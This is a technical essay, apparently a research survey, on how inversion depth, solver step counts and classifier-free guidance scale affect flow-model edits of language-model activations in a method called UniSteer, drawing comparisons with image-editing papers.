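In the exact example with s = 1, an edit without guidance at the RECAST setting of τ = 0.9 covers only 0.6 per cent of the gap. If UniSteer's activations have a similar spread, most of the effect on RECAST must come from guidance. With s = 0.2, a realistic spread for the larger Llama's raw activations, the same inversion time covers 12.6 per cent. A reader cannot tell whether τ = 0.9 makes a barely noticeable edit or a substantial one without knowing how UniSteer scales its activations.

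### Choosing the inversion time

The clearest evidence on the effect of deeper inversion comes from image editing. *UniEdit-Flow* (2025) describes an editor that inverts only a fraction α of the steps, so α plays the same role as λ. *ProEdit* (2025) reports results for this editor at α = 0.6 and 0.8. At the higher value, the match between image and prompt rose from 25.8 to 27.0, as scored by the image-text model CLIP. The background's similarity to the original fell from 29.5 to 24.1 decibels of peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure based on pixel errors. Both sets of results come from the same editor, so the comparison isolates the effect of α fairly well.

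Dao and colleagues also tested plain inversion all the way to noise. Of the methods they compared, it matched the target prompt best but preserved the source image worst. In one example, turning a cat into a dog also lost the cat's pose, the chair and the table. They found partial inversion sensitive to where it stopped, changing the image too much if it stopped too late and too little if it stopped too early.

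An edit can lose detail even though exact inversion is reversible, including at τ = 0, because the noise vector determines the source's details only together with the source description. Under another description, the same noise can lead to an image with a different pose or different furniture. A language-model activation could likewise stay on the manifold but lose information about the user's question. A shallow inversion limits this risk because the forward run has a shorter path over which to diverge.

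UniSteer's settings fit this pattern. It uses the shallowest inversion for RECAST, where a response has to stay on topic while meeting several requirements, and the deepest for AxBench, where the edit has to introduce a concept that the instruction doesn't call for. But this is weak evidence for a general rule, because Shi and colleagues tuned the settings for each benchmark and changed the guidance scale along with the inversion depth.

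When activations have a different scale, it makes more sense to match the ratio of noise to activation than to copy τ. In the one-number example, the shift depends only on

r = (1 − τ) / (sτ)

The ratio r is the spread of the noise part of the mixture divided by the spread of the activation part. Solving for τ gives τ = 1/(1 + rs). An edit with τ = 0.5 and s = 1 has r = 1. Getting the same r when s = 0.2 requires τ = 0.83. Keeping τ = 0.5 when s = 0.2 would cover 80 per cent of the gap instead of 29 per cent. The number of steps also limits the choice of τ, since a path of ten equal steps allows only multiples of 0.1.

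### Choosing the source description

The target description follows from what the user wants, but the same activation may have several reasonable source descriptions. To edit an ordinary answer towards "Be concise", the user could describe the original answer as ordinary or wordy, or use the null label.

The exact example shows what is at stake. Suppose that the flow model associates the source description with a mean of m instead of 0, and that everything else stays the same. The edit then moves each activation by

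(1 − m) · (1 − sτ/σ_τ)

The shift depends on the difference between the two descriptions, not on where the activation is. If the source description is "wordy" but the answer is already concise, the edit still moves the activation by the full amount and may overshoot. An exaggerated opposite with a mean of −1 doubles the shift, and a null label with a mean of 0.5, halfway between the two groups, halves it.

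Without guidance, using the target description in both directions doesn't shift the activation at all, so the source description has to differ from the target.

Evidence from image models is mixed on how much the source description affects reconstruction. Dao and colleagues reconstructed images with five inversion methods, with and without the source prompt. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the prompt improved every method by between 2.2 and 6.0 decibels. On FLUX, the difference was at most about 0.6 decibels, and two methods did slightly better without the prompt. *Editable Noise Map Inversion* (2025) reports no significant difference in reconstruction quality between the null label and the real prompt, but its method adjusts the noise to reduce reconstruction error, which may hide an effect of the prompt. An exact solver would return the original under any description, so these comparisons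 concern solver error and do not show which source description gives the best edit.

Shi and colleagues do not say which source condition they used for each benchmark. On RECAST this should matter little, because the only backward Euler step uses the velocity at t = 1, which in an ideal flow does not depend on the description. The deeper edits on the other benchmarks do depend on the source description, but less so at high guidance scales, because the guidance term compares only the target description with the null label.

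## Choosing the solver and the number of steps

The exact edits above assume a solver that follows the flow without error. Euler steps introduce errors, and with few steps the same edit comes out noticeably larger. The number of steps therefore helps control the strength of an edit, along with the inversion time and the guidance scale.

### How Euler errors build up

An Euler step of size h ends in the wrong place if the velocity changes along the way. Bondar gives the standard formula for the error of a single step, called the local error:

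e ≈ (h²/2) · d²a/dt²

The second derivative is the rate at which the velocity changes along the path. A point's velocity can change both because time passes and because the point moves to new positions.

Halving the step size h cuts the local error to a quarter but doubles the number of steps, so the total error roughly halves. The final error is therefore roughly proportional to h. This holds only when the steps are short enough that the velocity changes little within each one. The rest of the flow also stretches or shrinks the errors made in earlier steps.

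The earlier one-number example, with s = 1 and means of 0 and 1 under the source and target descriptions, shows the size of the effect. The edit starts from an activation of 0 and inverts to τ = 0.5. Inversion leaves the activation at 0, because the source velocity there is always zero, so the whole error comes from regeneration. The target velocity at a point x is

v(x, t) = 1 + (2t − 1)(x − t)/σₜ²

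with σₜ² = (1 − t)² + t². At t = 0.5 the velocity is 1, so a single step of 0.5 ends at 0.50. With two steps, the program moves to 0.25, finds that the velocity at t = 0.75 has fallen to 0.6, and ends at 0.25 + 0.25 · 0.6 = 0.40. The exact answer is 0.293.

The last column of the table shows the result of running an activation of 1 backward and then forward through the flow under the source description. An exact solver would return 1. All the figures come from the formulas, not from a language model.

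| Steps each way | Shift of an activation of 0 | Excess over exact shift | Activation of 1 after a round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.207 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.107 | 0.720 |
| 5 | 0.337 | 0.044 | 0.879 |
| 10 | 0.315 | 0.022 | 0.938 |
| 15 | 0.308 | 0.015 | 0.958 |
| Exact | 0.293 | 0 | 1 |

Going from 5 steps to 10 halves the excess, as the rule predicts. Shi and colleagues use 10 steps each way for TruthfulQA and 15 for Persona, both at τ = 0.5. In this example, without guidance, those step counts would make the edits about 8 and 5 per cent stronger than exact ones. Cutting the 15 steps to 2 to save time would make the edit 30 per cent stronger, and a guidance scale tuned for 15 steps might then be too high.

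Euler overshoots here because the target description affects the velocity less as t approaches 1, but each step uses the velocity at its start, where that effect is strongest. In a shallow edit, the gap between the target and source velocities shrinks to zero almost linearly. A single step applies the initial gap throughout, which gives twice the exact shift. At τ = 0.9 the exact shift is 0.0061 and the one-step shift is 0.0122.

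### Editing with one step each way

At t = 1, as noted earlier, an ideal model's velocity equals the activation itself under every description. The input then reveals nothing about the noise vector, which averages zero:

v*(a, 1, c) = E[ a₁ − a₀ | a₁ = a, c ] = a − 0 = a

The first Euler step of any inversion therefore gives

a − h · a = (1 − h)a

It shrinks every coordinate by the same fraction, whatever the source description. A real network only approximates this.

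On RECAST, Shi and colleagues take one step of 0.1 each way, so this first step is the whole inversion and turns a into 0.9a. The result would be the same for "Be verbose", "Be evil" and the null label. A training mixture at t = 0.9 would be 0.9a plus 0.1 times a noise vector, so the inverted point is such a mixture without the noise.

The forward step also has a simple meaning. A flow model can serve as a denoiser, which predicts the clean activation from a noisy mixture. Any mixture satisfies a₁ = aₜ + (1 − t)(a₁ − a₀), and taking averages on both sides gives the denoiser's prediction:

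D(x, t, c) = x + (1 − t) · v*(x, t, c)

At t = 0.9 the remaining time 1 − t equals the step size of 0.1, so the Euler step and the denoiser's prediction are the same calculation. Without guidance, the RECAST edit is

a′ = D(0.9a, 0.9, target)

With guidance, the forward run combines a prediction under the target description with one under the null label. A program could replace the backward run with a multiplication by 0.9, which would save one of the three network runs per token.

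This edit differs in kind from the exact one. If activations under the target description follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, the prediction is

a′ = m + f · (a − m), where f = 0.81s² / (0.01 + 0.81s²)

It moves every activation the same fraction of the way to m, so activations far from m move further and the differences between activations shrink. The exact edit shifts all activations equally when the two groups have the same spread. Each difference shrinks by 1.2 per cent when s = 1 but by 24 per cent when s = 0.2. These differences include what distinguishes one token from another.

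### Directions with little variation

Euler inversion does worst along directions in which activations hardly vary. Take s = 0.01 and a step of h = 1/30, the size used for Persona. After the first backward step, the noise part of a mixture has a standard deviation of 1/30, more than three times the spread of the activations themselves. The exact flow therefore has to spread the points out, and it enlarges each activation's deviation from the mean by a factor of

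σₜ/s = 0.0347/0.01 ≈ 3.5

The Euler step multiplies the deviation by 1 − h, or 0.967, when the exact flow would more than triple it. Later steps enlarge the deviation, but not enough to make up for this. By τ = 0.5, the exact flow has enlarged it by a factor of 50, and 15 Euler steps by a factor of only 14.

The errors on the way back to the activation do not cancel the errors of inversion. Write the velocity of a deviation as k times the deviation, where k depends on t. A backward step from time t multiplies the deviation by 1 − hk, and a forward step from the same time multiplies it by 1 + hk. Together they give

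(1 − hk)(1 + hk) = 1 − h²k²

This is below 1 whether k is positive or negative, so an Euler round trip in this example always shrinks the deviation. The size of k never exceeds 1 when s = 1, but k reaches about −50 near t = 1 when s = 0.01.

With 15 steps each way to τ = 0.5, a round trip under one description keeps 96 per cent of the deviation for s = 1, 85 per cent for s = 0.2 and only 8 per cent for s = 0.01. With 150 steps each way, the figure for s = 0.01 rises to about 77 per cent. The velocity along a narrow direction changes most when 1 − t is about as large as s, so the solver's steps must be shorter than s there.

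Standardising the activations does not remove the problem, because it gives every coordinate a spread of 1 but, if coordinates are correlated, some combinations still vary very little. Shi and colleagues report neither the spread of their activations along such directions nor the round-trip error, so the loss in UniSteer is unknown. It might be harmless if those directions don't affect the language model's later layers. But two descriptions can also differ most clearly where activations vary least, as the shallow edits in the earlier example did. The overall length of the error would be a poor measure of this loss, because narrow directions contribute almost nothing to a vector's length.

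### Uneven step sizes

A solver can take short steps where the velocity changes fast and long ones elsewhere, with the same number of network runs. Bondar chooses the flow times with a function α, so that step i of N starts at t = α(i/N). One of the functions is

α(u) = 2u − u²

The step schedule covers three quarters of the path from noise to data in the first half of the steps, then takes shorter steps. Bondar argues that learned velocities tend to vary most near the data, so short steps are most useful there.

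A related function, (3u − u³)/2, lowered the Fréchet distance to real images by up to 19.8 per cent when applied to a publicly available model of small photographs without retraining. Training a new model with the same function lowered it by 17.4 per cent with 4 steps and by 10.4 per cent with 50. These tests generated images from noise and did not invert any.

The idea should suit inversion too, because narrow directions need short steps near t = 1. Applying α(u) = 2u − u² to the stretch between τ = 0.5 and t = 1, with 15 steps, makes the first backward step 1/450 long and the last 29/450. In the one-number calculation, a round trip then keeps 59 per cent of the deviation for s = 0.01, up from 8 per cent, and 94 per cent for s = 1, down from 96. The gain is large and the loss is small, but the toy example doesn't show how much of an activation's useful content lies in narrow directions.

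### Looking up the velocity twice

Second-order solvers use two velocities per step to account for changes in speed or direction during the step. The midpoint rule takes half a step, computes the velocity there and uses it for the whole step from the original point. Heun's rule takes a full trial step and averages the velocities at its two ends. For small steps, halving the step size h cuts the final error of either rule to about a quarter, compared with a half for Euler. Each step takes two network runs, or four in a guided forward run.

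In the regeneration example, the exact shift is 0.293. Using two velocity lookups each, two Euler steps give a shift of 0.40, one Heun step gives 0.375 and one midpoint step gives 0.30. The midpoint result is this close partly by luck, but midpoint also does better on a round trip, returning an activation of 1 as 0.98, while two Euler steps return it as 0.72.

Narrow directions remain difficult for the midpoint method. For s = 0.01 and h = 1/30, its first backward step enlarges the deviation by a factor of 2.5, when the correct factor is 3.5. This is clearly better than Euler, which shrinks the deviation, but a second-order rule still needs steps that are short compared with s.

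*Free Lunch for Stabilizing Rectified Flow Inversion* (Wang, Zhu and Zhang, 2026) describes two second-order solvers designed for flow models. RF-Solver computes a second velocity halfway through each step and uses the difference between the two velocities to estimate how fast the velocity is changing. FireFlow reaches the midpoint using the velocity it computed in the previous step, so it runs the network only once per step.

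### Undoing the sampler instead of the flow

A round trip can also succeed if the errors on the way back cancel those on the way forward. A forward Euler step from t − h to t uses the velocity at its noisier end. Undoing that step exactly would require

a(t − h) = a(t) − h · v(a(t − h), t − h, c)

The unknown point a(t − h) appears on both sides of the equation. Plain inversion instead uses the velocity at a(t) and time t, which causes the mismatch described earlier.

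*UniEdit-Flow* introduces an inversion method called Uni-Inv that estimates the missing velocity with a predictor and a corrector:

1. From a(t), take a trial step to time t − h with the velocity saved from the previous step.
2. Look up the velocity at the trial point and at time t − h.
3. Return to a(t) and take the real step with this new velocity.

Uni-Inv runs the network once per step, plus once at the start. For a smooth velocity field, the mismatch between a backward step and its forward counterpart shrinks as h³, compared with h² for plain inversion. A simpler fix keeps the current point but gives the network the noisier time. In the paper's test on an image generated from known noise, this fix was more accurate than plain inversion but less accurate than Uni-Inv.

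Uni-Inv retraces the Euler sampler's steps rather than the exact flow. In the two-step example, it inverts an activation of 1 to 0.85 and regenerates it as 1.02, while plain Euler inverts it to 0.60 and regenerates it as 0.72. Uni-Inv therefore reconstructs the activation much better, even though its intermediate point is farther from the exact flow's 0.707. It doesn't change the strength of the edit. An activation of 0 still moves by 0.40 under the new description, instead of the exact flow's 0.293, because the forward run still takes two Euler steps.

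A reversible solver achieves perfect cancellation. One simple design keeps two copies of the activation, p and q, and updates each with the velocity at the other:

p ← p − h · v(q, t, c), then q ← q − h · v(p, t − h, c)

The program undoes a step by applying the updates in reverse order with opposite signs. It still has every value that the velocities depend on, so the round trip is exact apart from rounding, for any network and any step size. However, each step requires two network runs, and the two copies can diverge. The edit under a new description still contains solver error. An exact round trip would also remove the reconstruction error that UniSteer uses to classify activations.

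### Evidence from image reconstruction

*UniEdit-Flow* compares five solvers on 13,400 captioned photographs. Each solver inverted each image all the way to noise and reconstructed it with nearly the same total number of network runs, about 100 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 60 for FLUX. Solvers with two runs per step therefore took half as many steps. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where an increase of 10 decibels means one tenth of the squared pixel error.

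| Solver | Stable Diffusion 3, no caption | Stable Diffusion 3, caption | FLUX, no caption | FLUX, caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | 16.54 | 16.80 | 11.10 | 11.43 |
| Heun | 16.98 | 16.89 | 11.77 | 12.17 |
| RF-Solver | 15.43 | 18.52 | 16.97 | 16.38 |
| FireFlow | 19.60 | 20.85 | 18.15 | 17.59 |
| Uni-Inv | 21.81 | 23.41 | 22.15 | 20.91 |

Heun improves on Euler by less than 1 decibel in every column, and RF-Solver does worse than Euler in one of them. For a fixed number of network runs, using a better rule with longer steps does not reliably improve accuracy. The two best methods, Uni-Inv and FireFlow, need only one new network run per step, so their steps can stay short.

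Wang and colleagues keep the solver and correct the velocity. Their Proximal-Mean Inversion (PMI) keeps a running average of the velocities since the start of inversion. At each step, it shifts the new velocity by a set length in a direction that favours agreement with this average and with the previous velocity. This requires no extra network runs. Their bound on PMI's error per step scales as h², like Euler's, so the method does not gain an order of accuracy.

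PMI was tested on FLUX with 700 images, using 30 steps for Euler and 12 for Heun, RF-Solver and FireFlow. With captions, it improved reconstructions by 0.5 decibels for Euler and by 0.7 to 1.6 decibels for the other solvers. Without captions, the gains ranged from 0.9 to 2.1 decibels. One measure of perceived difference became slightly worse for Euler with captions.

PMI is based on the idea that the velocity should stay nearly constant along a path. That may be a fair approximation for some image models, but it fails in the bell-curve example, where the velocity of an activation of 1 falls from 1 at t = 1 to 0 at t = 0.5. An average over past velocities would lag behind the true velocity. PMI could therefore harm activations whose flow behaves like the example, but only a test on activations would show whether it does.

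The two papers report conflicting results for Heun. In Wang and colleagues' test, 12 Heun steps beat 30 Euler steps by 7 decibels with captions, despite needing fewer network runs. But the papers used different images, and Wang and colleagues reused some of the network's internal values from the inversion during reconstruction, which *UniEdit-Flow* avoids. Wang and colleagues' pseudocode also gives the midpoint rule for the method they call Heun. So even for images, the advantage of a second-order solver depends on the set-up.

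The 7-decibel difference also disappears when the prompt changes. In Wang and colleagues' editing test, Euler preserved the background at 20.57 decibels with 50 network runs, and Heun at 20.51 with 48. Euler scored 25.73 for matching the new prompt, and Heun scored 25.79. This fits the earlier finding in *FlowOpt* that better reconstruction did not consistently produce better edits. A more accurate solver removes one source of unwanted change, but the new prompt causes most of the background changes in these edits.

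### Replacing inversion with fresh noise

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reversible Inversion for Training-Free Exemplar-guided Image Editing*, skip the backward run, so despite its name their method is not a reversible solver. They use a flow model conditioned on a picture to make an object in a source picture look like an object in a reference picture. They start from fresh noise, follow the flow conditioned on the source picture until t = 0.2, and then condition it on the reference picture for the rest of the run.

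The method reached a Fréchet distance of 5.01 to real images with 18 network runs. FireFlow scored 7.16 with the same number of runs, and plain inversion scored 33.76 with 56. But the score of 5.01 depends partly on a mask that marks the region to change. Without the mask, Li and colleagues obtained 7.05, and the background matched the source about as well as with FireFlow. The method is therefore much better than plain inversion but only marginally better than a good inversion solver.

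A faster variant replaces the network's velocity in the first stage with one that points straight at the source picture. Following that velocity from the noise to t = 0.2 gives

0.8 · noise + 0.2 · source

This mixes the source with fresh noise, the same operation Luo and colleagues use to repair steered activations. With the mask, it scored 4.90 using 14 network runs, so the simpler first stage did not reduce quality on this measure.

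An activation editor could do the same by adding noise to an activation and then following the flow under the target description. This would need no source description or backward run, and would make no inversion error. But the noise hides details of the activation, which the forward run has to fill in, and each draw of noise gives a different edit. Inversion is worthwhile only if it preserves more of the original than this alternative does, and an Euler inversion that loses most of the narrow directions may not preserve much more in those directions.

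### When one step is enough

Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues (*When One Step Is Enough*, 2026) compared one Euler step with the usual 4 to 10 in flow models that control robots. These models turn noise into movements, given camera images and a written instruction. The researchers tested six of them, with 450 million to 4.7 billion parameters, and a smaller model with 211 million. Every comparison in simulation used the same trained model and starting conditions for both step counts.

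In 23 of 36 simulated comparisons, one step and more steps performed equivalently. For success rates, this meant a difference of less than 3 percentage points with statistical confidence. Four comparisons favoured more steps, two favoured one step and seven were inconclusive. Using one step reduced performance mainly in smaller models on long tasks. For instance, the 211-million-parameter model's success rate fell from 68.4 to 53.8 per cent on one set of long tasks. On a real robot arm, extra steps brought no consistent benefit.

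A short derivation helps to explain both the success and its limits. At t = 0 the input is pure noise and reveals nothing about the data, so the ideal velocity is E[a₁ | c] − x. One Euler step across the whole path gives

x + 1 · (E[a₁ | c] − x) = E[a₁ | c]

With a single step, the noise cancels, and every draw gives the average of all outputs that fit the condition. If the camera images and the instruction allow only one sensible movement, the average is a good movement. If they allow several, every draw is still their average rather than one of them picked at random.

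Sujit and colleagues found this narrowing in a task with 24 valid routes around obstacles. One large model used 19 of the routes with several steps and 8 with one step. With one step, three other models used a single route and still succeeded at least 99.5 per cent of the time.

A text description such as "Be concise" narrows down an activation far less than a camera image narrows down the next movement. A full inversion in one step would take every activation a to a − 1 · a = 0, and one forward step would then replace it with the average activation for the target description, whatever the user had asked. In a shallow edit, the starting point 0.9a still contains the original activation, so one step loses much less. A sensible number of steps therefore depends on the depth of the edit, and UniSteer uses more steps for deeper inversions.

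### Twenty steps in GLP

Luo and colleagues used GLP to generate activations for the larger Llama with different numbers of steps. They plotted the samples along the two directions in which activations vary most. With few steps, the samples covered only part of the region that real activations occupy. At about 20 steps, they became hard to tell from real activations, and the Fréchet distance followed the same trend.

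This is useful evidence about generation, but it cannot show that 20 steps are enough for inversion. The test runs the flow in only one direction and compares whole groups of activations. Inversion has to return each activation to its original value, and two groups can match overall even if individual activations have been swapped.

The measures are also least sensitive to errors in narrow directions, where Euler is least accurate. In the one-number calculation, 20 Euler steps from noise reproduce 94 per cent of the correct spread when s = 1 but only 19 per cent when s = 0.01. A plot of the two widest directions leaves out the narrow ones. The Fréchet distance includes them, but if a direction with s = 0.01 collapsed to a single point, it would add only 0.01² = 0.0001 to the distance, compared with a floor of 2.60 for this Llama.

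Shi and colleagues use Euler steps throughout and report no comparison of solvers or step counts. Luo and colleagues vary the number of steps for generation, and an ablation of FLAS, a flow-based editor with no inversion stage, also varies the step count, but neither test measures how well a solver inverts an activation. UniSteer's own benchmarks don't isolate the effect of step count, because those that differ in step count also differ in task and in the guidance scales tried.

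## Choosing the guidance scale

Guidance changes the velocity that the solver follows. Shi and colleagues tried guidance scales from 5 to 70. The effect of a scale depends on the inversion time, because both settings control how far a description moves an activation.

### Exaggerating a description

Classifier-free guidance computes two velocities at the same point, one under the description c and one under the null label ∅, and exaggerates the difference between them:

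v_w = v_∅ + w(v_c − v_∅)

With a guidance scale of w = 0, the description has no effect, and with w = 1 the result is the ordinary velocity under the description. If one coordinate of the velocity is 0.2 without the description and 0.3 with it, w = 8 gives 0.2 + 8 · (0.3 − 0.2) = 1.0.

Some papers count w differently. *Guidance Breaks the Fitted Operator* (Zhang, 2026) uses w = 0 for the ordinary velocity under the description, so a value of 6.5 there is 7.5 here. Shi and colleagues do not print their editing formula, so their scales could be one higher in the notation used here. A difference of one would matter for a scale of 5 but hardly for one of 50.

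Peng and Ma (2026), in *Classifier-Free Guidance in Flow Matching*, derive what the difference between the two velocities means in an ideal flow model:

v_c − v_∅ = ((1 − t)/t) · ∇ log p(c | x)

Here p(c | x) is the probability that a mixture x at flow time t belongs to the description c, and ∇ gives the direction and rate of steepest increase. Guidance therefore moves x towards points where the description is more probable. The factor (1 − t)/t falls from 1.5 at t = 0.4 to 0.11 at t = 0.9, so guidance has little to amplify in a shallow edit.

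### How depth and guidance combine

In the earlier one-number example, activations have mean 0 under the source description, mean 1 under the target description and the same spread s under both. Suppose that the null label also has mean 0 and spread s. The velocity then depends linearly on the mean, and multiplying the difference by w has the same effect as moving the target mean from 1 to w. The exact edit becomes

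a′ = a + w(1 − sτ/σ_τ)

The shift is w times the shift without guidance. The table applies this to UniSteer's settings with s = 1, so its shifts are calculated, not measured. For Persona, Shi and colleagues tried scales from 8 to 29 in steps of 3.

| Benchmark | τ | Scales tried | Shift without guidance | Shift with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECAST-5 and RECAST-10 | 0.9 | 5 to 30 | 0.006 | 0.03 to 0.18 |
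| TruthfulQA | 0.5 | 5 to 25 | 0.293 | 1.5 to 7.3 |
| Persona | 0.5 | 8 to 29 | 0.293 | 2.3 to 8.5 |
| AxBench | 0.4 | 50 to 70 | 0.445 | 22 to 31 |

A shift of 1 covers the gap between the source and target means. By this calculation, the RECAST edits cover less than a fifth of the gap, while the AxBench edits move more than twenty times the gap. The shifts on RECAST and Persona differ by a factor of 46, even though their scales are nearly equal (30 and 29).

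The size of the shift also depends on how the activations are scaled. With s = 0.2, the RECAST range would give shifts of 0.6 to 3.8 instead of 0.03 to 0.18.

Guidance also multiplies solver errors. Fifteen Euler steps each way to τ = 0.5 overshoot the unguided shift by 0.015, so at w = 29 they overshoot the guided shift by about 0.4 of the gap. The single Euler step on RECAST doubles the shift at every guidance scale.

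### When guidance erases differences

The shift grows without limit in this example because the target and null groups have the same spread. In most directions the null group should be wider, since it contains the activations of every description, and strong guidance behaves very differently there.

Suppose the target group has a spread of 0.5, and the source and null groups each have a spread of 1. The next table, also calculated from the formulas, shows where exact edits with τ = 0.5 move two activations that start at 0 and 1.

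| Guidance scale w | Equal spreads: from 0 | Equal spreads: from 1 | Narrower target: from 0 | Narrower target: from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 1.29 | 0.55 | 1.19 |
| 8 | 2.34 | 3.34 | 1.37 | 1.40 |
| 29 | 8.49 | 9.49 | 1.35 | 1.35 |

With the narrower target, the edit multiplies the distance between two activations by 0.632^w, so at w = 8 only 2.6 per cent of it remains. The activations gather near 4/3, the value at which the target description is most probable compared with the null label. The edit no longer overshoots by much, but it gives every activation nearly the same value, whatever the token or the user's question.

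Peng and Ma saw a similar concentration when they generated points from a known distribution of eight clusters arranged in a circle. When the condition covered three neighbouring clusters of equal size, the middle cluster received 34 per cent of the points without extra guidance and 69 per cent with a scale of 3. When the condition covered one cluster, the same scale cut the variance of the points by about three quarters.

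If the target group is wider than the null group, guidance spreads activations apart instead. With a target spread of 2 and a null spread of 1, an exact edit to τ = 0.5 at w = 8 makes the differences between activations 6.6 times as large. Zhang points out that in the extreme case, where the null group has no spread, the guided flow is itself unstable and no solver can fix that.

### What scales of 50 or more may mean

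Dao and colleagues list guidance scales between 2 and 13.5 for the image editors they compare. UniSteer's scales for AxBench are several times higher, and there are at least two possible reasons.

The flow model may have learned the descriptions only weakly, which is plausible because the labels in the training data are coarse. If it learned 2 per cent of the true difference between two descriptions, a scale of 50 would restore the full difference. The real difference between the groups may also be small. If their means are only 0.05 standard deviations apart, the AxBench shift of 22 to 31 times that difference is just 1.1 to 1.6 standard deviations, which could leave the activation within its normal range.

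Alternatively, the edits may push activations beyond anything in the training data. Peng and Ma prove for their circle of clusters that moving outward past a cluster can keep raising the probability of its label while the density of the data falls towards zero. Guidance can therefore keep pushing activations outward after they have left the region covered by the data. *Rectified-CFG++ for Flow Based Models* (2025) adds that flow models follow a fixed path, without the fresh noise that can correct such drift in some diffusion samplers.

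*Particle Dynamics of Flow Matching and Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) describes how, early in generation from noise, guidance pulls a point towards an extrapolated mean that moves further from the data as w grows. UniSteer's edits skip the earliest part because they start at t = 0.4 or later, but the much larger guidance scales could offset this.

The one-number example cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it assumes that the network has learned both groups perfectly. AxBench scores can't either, because an activation could leave its normal range and still lead to a readable sentence about the right concept. A direct test would compare the length of the edit and the spread of the edited activations with those of real activations.

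### Guidance in one direction or both

Image-editing methods usually apply guidance when regenerating the image but not when inverting it, so using the same description for both steps does not return the original, even with an exact solver.

Two other arrangements avoid this. A program can guide both runs with the same scale, or it can invert without guidance and measure the difference on the way back from the source description instead of the null label:

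v = v_source + w(v_target − v_source)

According to Dao and colleagues, two of the image editors they tested, UniEdit and FlowAlign, use this second formula. If the source and target descriptions are the same, the guidance term is zero and the edit returns the original at any scale.

The table compares the three methods in the one-number example with equal spreads, τ = 0.5 and w = 8. The means are 0 for the source, 1 for the target and 0.5 for the null label. The third column uses the target description in both directions.

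| Method | Shift from source to target | Shift with the same description | Network runs per pair of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance on the way back only | 1.32 | 1.03 | 3 |
| Guidance in both directions | 2.34 | 0 | 4 |
| Source description as baseline | 2.34 | 0 | 3 |

The same scale can therefore give quite different edits. With guidance only on the way back, an activation that already fits the target description still moves by a full gap.

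A serious drawback of guiding the inversion is that the network can have to predict velocities far from any point in its training data. Guidance squeezes activations together on the way forward wherever a description's group is narrow, so it spreads them apart on the way back. If the source group has a spread of 0.5, the null group has a spread of 1 and both have a mean of 0, guided inversion at w = 8 takes an activation of 1 to about 28 at τ = 0.5, where training mixtures have a spread of only 0.56. Using the source description as the baseline gives the same shift in the table without this problem.

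Shi and colleagues do not say whether they guide the inversion. Guidance should hardly matter for RECAST, because in an ideal flow the single backward step does not depend on the description, but it could change the result of the deeper edits a great deal.

### Why strong guidance needs shorter steps

Guidance makes the velocity change faster in directions where the description's group is much narrower than the null group. Suppose that the description allows only one value in some direction. Without guidance, the velocity at time t would carry an activation to that value in exactly the remaining time, 1 − t. With a guidance scale of w the velocity is about w times as high, and an Euler step longer than

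h = (1 − t)/w

crosses to the other side of the value.

At t = 0.5 and w = 29, the longest step that avoids crossing is 0.017. UniSteer uses steps of 0.033 for Persona, so the highest scales would overshoot in such directions from the first forward step. This problem doesn't occur in directions where the description's group is almost as wide as the null group.

Zhang calculates how many steps a diffusion sampler needs to avoid crossing. In the notation used here, for a range of noise levels from 80 down to 0.002 in equal steps on a logarithmic scale, the number is at least

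N = ln(80/0.002) / ln(w/(w − 1))

This gives about 74 steps at w = 7.5. For large w, the number of steps N grows roughly in proportion to w.

The last Euler step always covers all the remaining time. As Zhang shows, it lands exactly on an extrapolated prediction of the clean activation:

D_∅ + w(D_c − D_∅)

D_c and D_∅ are the denoiser's predictions with and without the description. On RECAST, this step is the whole forward run, so the edit produces D_∅ + w(D_c − D_∅). This resembles ordinary steering, except that the vector D_c − D_∅ depends on the activation, the token's position and the text.

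A calculation for the RECAST setting shows how much error the single Euler step introduces. Suppose the target group has a spread of 0.5, and the source and null groups have a spread of 1. At w = 5, an exact edit keeps 91 per cent of the difference between two activations, and the Euler step keeps 81 per cent. At w = 30, the exact edit keeps 58 per cent, while the Euler step slightly reverses the difference, leaving −6 per cent.

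Zhang proposes a different coefficient for the guidance term, so that a step can approach the description's value without crossing it. This change requires no extra network runs. In a test on 50,000 small images with 8 steps and a scale of 9, it lowered the Fréchet distance to real images from 27.9 to 20.9. A classifier recognised the intended object about equally often, in 94.8 per cent of images against 95.1. But the kernel inception distance, a second measure of image quality, worsened from 0.011 to 0.018.

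This correction would not suit a one-step edit, such as UniSteer's RECAST edit, because it would remove all the guidance. When a step covers all the remaining time, the new coefficient is zero, so the result is the ordinary prediction D_c at every guidance scale.

### Damage that more steps do not remove

More steps make the solver follow the guided flow more closely, but that flow may itself give the wrong result. Peng and Ma generated images of a given class with 20 and 50 network runs. At a guidance scale of 1.5, the additional runs improved the Fréchet distance from 3.58 to 2.39, but at 2.5 it worsened slightly, from 6.22 to 6.52. This suggests that the guidance, not the solver, caused most of the error at the higher scale.

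They also tested the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 with 5,000 captions. Guidance is meant to strengthen the match between image and caption, but the match, scored by CLIP, rose slightly from 0.317 at a scale of 3 to 0.319 at 5, then fell to 0.305 at 9. The Fréchet distance worsened with each increase in scale, from 26.9 to 40.8.

Their remedy is to limit the length of the predicted clean image. At each step, the program uses the highest guidance scale, up to the one the user chose, that keeps this length within a set factor of the length without extra guidance. With this limit and a chosen scale of 9, the Fréchet distance was 25.6 and the CLIP score was 0.318.

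The limit needs no extra network runs, which makes it attractive for activations. But Peng and Ma note that length depends on the coordinate system. A few coordinates with large values could dominate the length of a raw activation and hide a harmful change in the others, so the method would probably need standardised activations.

In *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance of Flow Matching via Manifold Projection*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain sensitivity to the guidance scale by the difference between the predictions with and without the condition. During sampling, they add a correction that moves the image towards points where the two predictions agree.

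### Blending the source and target velocities

Dao and colleagues keep the guidance scale but hold the edit closer to the original path. Their image editor, SteerFlow, stores the velocities from the inversion and combines them with the guided target velocities on the way back:

v_edit = v_source + α(v_target − v_source)

With α = 0 the program retraces the source path, and with α = 1 it makes an ordinary guided edit. Dao and colleagues change α during the run:

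α = cos(v_source, v_target) · (1 − (1 − t)^γ)

The cosine is 1 if the two velocities point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, so α falls when the edit pulls away from the source path. The second factor keeps the edit close to the source near the noise and lets it move away later. Using the stored velocities requires no extra network runs.

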